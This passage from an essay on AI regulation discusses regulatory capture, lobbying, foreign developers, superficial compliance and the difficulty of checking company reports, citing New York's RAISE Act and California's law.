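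A related danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI regulators depend on the industry for expertise and may depend on it for money. The industry would fund the body Hassabis proposed, which would operate under federal oversight. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that became the RAISE Act's final text, makes large developers share the cost of the state's new office. Because the charge is compulsory, a developer can't withhold it after an unwelcome decision, much as the factories in Gujarat couldn't withhold fees from auditors who were paid from a central pool.

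Companies can also weaken a rule before it is enacted. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI's requests for regulation will be more convincing if it supports specific bills that would burden it.

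Developers abroad may not follow the rules. In the same article, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". European law applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, but a fine may be hard to collect from a foreign laboratory that gives its models away and has no offices there. A domestic rule would still relieve the pressure American developers put on one another.

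Companies may also comply with a rule without making anything safer. California can fine large developers that break their own safety frameworks, so precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. Large developers must send the state summaries of "any assessment" of internal risk, but Arnold and Llerena point out that without minimum standards for assessments, such a duty encourages companies to do fewer of them or do them badly.

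It is hard to tell how well companies are complying. A watchdog group alleged in February that OpenAI had broken California's law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The state could find out by choosing reports at random and checking them against the company's original records, as the engineers in Gujarat did with the auditors' readings. It would need new powers and enough staff who could understand what they found.
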